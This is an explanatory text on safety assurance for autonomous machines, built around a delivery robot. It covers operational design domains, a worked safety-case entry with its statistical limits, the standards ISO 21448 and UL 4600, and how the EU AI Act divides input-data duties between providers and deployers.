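### Choosing where the machine may operate

Engineers can make a precondition easier to support by limiting where and when the machine works. A delivery company might restrict its robots to mapped pavements in one district, between 8 am and 8 pm, in no more than light rain and at air temperatures above 3 degrees. These limits define the robots' operational design domain. The standard ISO 34503 sorts such limits into scenery, environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as traffic.

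The company now needs evidence only for those conditions, but its guarantee has a new precondition, which is that the robot is inside the domain. Some limits are easier to check than others. A program can compare the time with the permitted hours if its clock is right. The temperature limit is harder to check because it is meant to avoid ice, and air temperature is only a proxy for ice. On a clear night, a pavement can lose enough heat to freeze while the air above it is still at 2 or 3 degrees, so the designers may need a higher threshold or shorter winter hours.

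*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) points out that a vehicle must also keep checking whether the conditions assumed in its validation still hold. If heavy rain starts while a robot is halfway across a road, the robot has to finish crossing in conditions it was not approved for. Engineers should therefore test the fallback in such conditions as well as in those it was approved for.

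### One entry in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In the form Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, developers divide the main claim into smaller claims until each branch ends in evidence, a stated assumption, a separate case, or a doubt they have decided to accept. At each step, the larger claim must follow logically from the smaller ones. If developers divide "the robot is safe" into one claim per hazard, for instance, they must also claim that the list of hazards is complete. They can support that claim by carefully applying an accepted method of hazard analysis, but they cannot prove it because of McCarthy's qualification problem.

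Consider an imaginary robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react, and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It stops after 1.2 metres and 1.3 seconds. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.95 metres in that time, so the robot must detect the person at least 3.15 metres away. With a small margin, the developers choose 3.5 metres. Their entry for the scanner might read:

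| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The laser scanner detects every person who is in its line of sight 3.5 metres ahead. |
| Guarantee that needs it | The robot stops before touching anyone who walks towards it at up to 1.5 metres per second. |
| Related entries | Braking strength; walking speed; people who step out from hiding closer than 3.5 metres. |
| Domain | Mapped pavements, 8:00 to 20:00, above 3 degrees, no more than light rain. |
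| Evidence | 300,000 approaches recorded on the street and compared with camera footage, with no misses. 3,000 staged approaches, including children, wheelchair users and people in black clothing, with no misses. |
| What the evidence supports | At most 1 miss in 100,000 street approaches, with 95% confidence. At 10 approaches an hour, this is 1 miss in 10,000 hours. |
| Who watches it | A monitor on the robot compares the scanner with the camera. The fleet's safety manager reviews every disagreement within a day. |
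| What happens if it fails | The robot stops when the two sensors disagree. After one confirmed miss, the manager limits the fleet to 0.5 metres per second. After a second, the manager withdraws the fleet until engineers find the cause. |
| Accepted doubts | The scanner and the camera may both miss the same person. The recordings include no snow on the ground. |
| Next review | Before winter, and after any change to the scanner, software or routes. |

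The weakest part of this entry is the figure of 1 in 100,000, because the rule of three assumes independent trials. If the 300,000 approaches came from 2,000 commuters who pass the robots every day, and a miss depends mainly on a person's height and clothing, the company has in effect tested 2,000 people. The bound on the share of people the scanner misses would be 3/2,000, or about 1 in 670. Recording the same commuters for another year would hardly improve that bound, but recording for a month in a different district might.

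One confirmed miss in n trials would raise the 95% bound on the miss rate only from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 63,000. The manager slows the fleet because whatever caused the miss may affect many more people tomorrow.

A full case contains many such entries, and their failure rates add up. If ten preconditions each fail at most once in 10,000 hours, together they fail at most once in 1,000 hours.

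Bloomfield and Rushby allow some doubts to remain, provided developers have looked for all credible ones and are confident that none of those left would change the decision to use the system. For the robot, the missing snow recordings may be acceptable in July, since the domain excludes freezing temperatures. The possibility that both sensors miss the same person is harder to accept, because nobody knows how often it happens and a serious injury could result. The company could reduce this doubt by adding a touch-sensitive bumper, which doesn't depend on seeing anyone.

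The requirement is demanding, but it covers only doubts that somebody has raised. A safety case for the radar at Thule could have passed every review if no reviewer had thought of the moon. Independent reviewers make such an oversight less likely, especially if the company rewards them for finding objections. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that a single number does not measure how much confidence a case deserves. They want assessors to weigh the evidence for the claim, the objections to it and the remaining doubts.

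### Standards for machines that work as designed

Traditional vehicle safety standards deal mainly with faults, such as a broken wire or a program error. ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs without a fault. For example, low sun may blind a working camera, or a driver may misuse a feature in a way the manufacturer could have foreseen. The standard calls the circumstances that set off hazardous behaviour "triggering conditions".

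The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazardous situations by changing the design or restricting its use. They reduce the unknown ones by finding them through analysis, simulation and long test drives. They cannot learn from the standard how many remain unknown. If a hazardous situation occurs once in ten million kilometres, a test of one million kilometres will probably not include it.

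UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case. It lists many topics that the case must address, from worn sensors to people who behave unpredictably, but generally leaves developers to set and justify the pass marks. It also calls for measurements during operation that would reveal when a claim in the case has become false. For the robot, one such measurement could be the number of confirmed misses per 100,000 approaches.

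Both standards make it harder to overlook a precondition. A company that complies has looked for gaps systematically, which is a reason to trust its case more. But compliance does not show that it found them all, and two competent companies may judge the same evidence differently.

### Who must answer for the input data

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* proposes that whoever deploys a system trained or guided by a model of the physical world should first establish that the model is valid for the intended use. It also recommends asking who approved the evidence and who can stop the deployment if the evidence proves inadequate. The proposed framework has no legal force.

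The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility for an AI system between its provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. The Act defines input data as any data that a system receives or acquires directly and uses to produce its output, which includes both sensor readings and typed text.

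Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must examine their assumptions about what the training and test data are supposed to measure and represent. They must also give deployers instructions that describe foreseeable circumstances that could make the system less accurate or create risks and, where appropriate, include specifications for the input data. After the sale, they must collect and analyse data on how the system performs.

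Deployers must follow the instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, they must inform the provider and suspend its use. To the extent that they control the input data, they must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

That last duty doesn't require the data to be true. Suppose an employer uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. The employer would probably breach the duty by feeding the system scans too blurred to read, or documents in a language the provider never tested. But a forged degree certificate can be relevant and look typical. The employer may have other reasons to check certificates, but this provision doesn't clearly require it to.

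The duty also covers only what the deployer controls. If the delivery robot counted as high-risk, the duty would extend to the routes and hours its operator controls, but not to the people on the pavement. The operator would breach its duties if it sent robots out at minus 5 degrees against the instructions, and the provider would breach its own if it knew about the ice problem and left it out of the instructions. Under the input-data provisions, nobody is to blame if a pedestrian does something that neither could reasonably have foreseen.

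These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.
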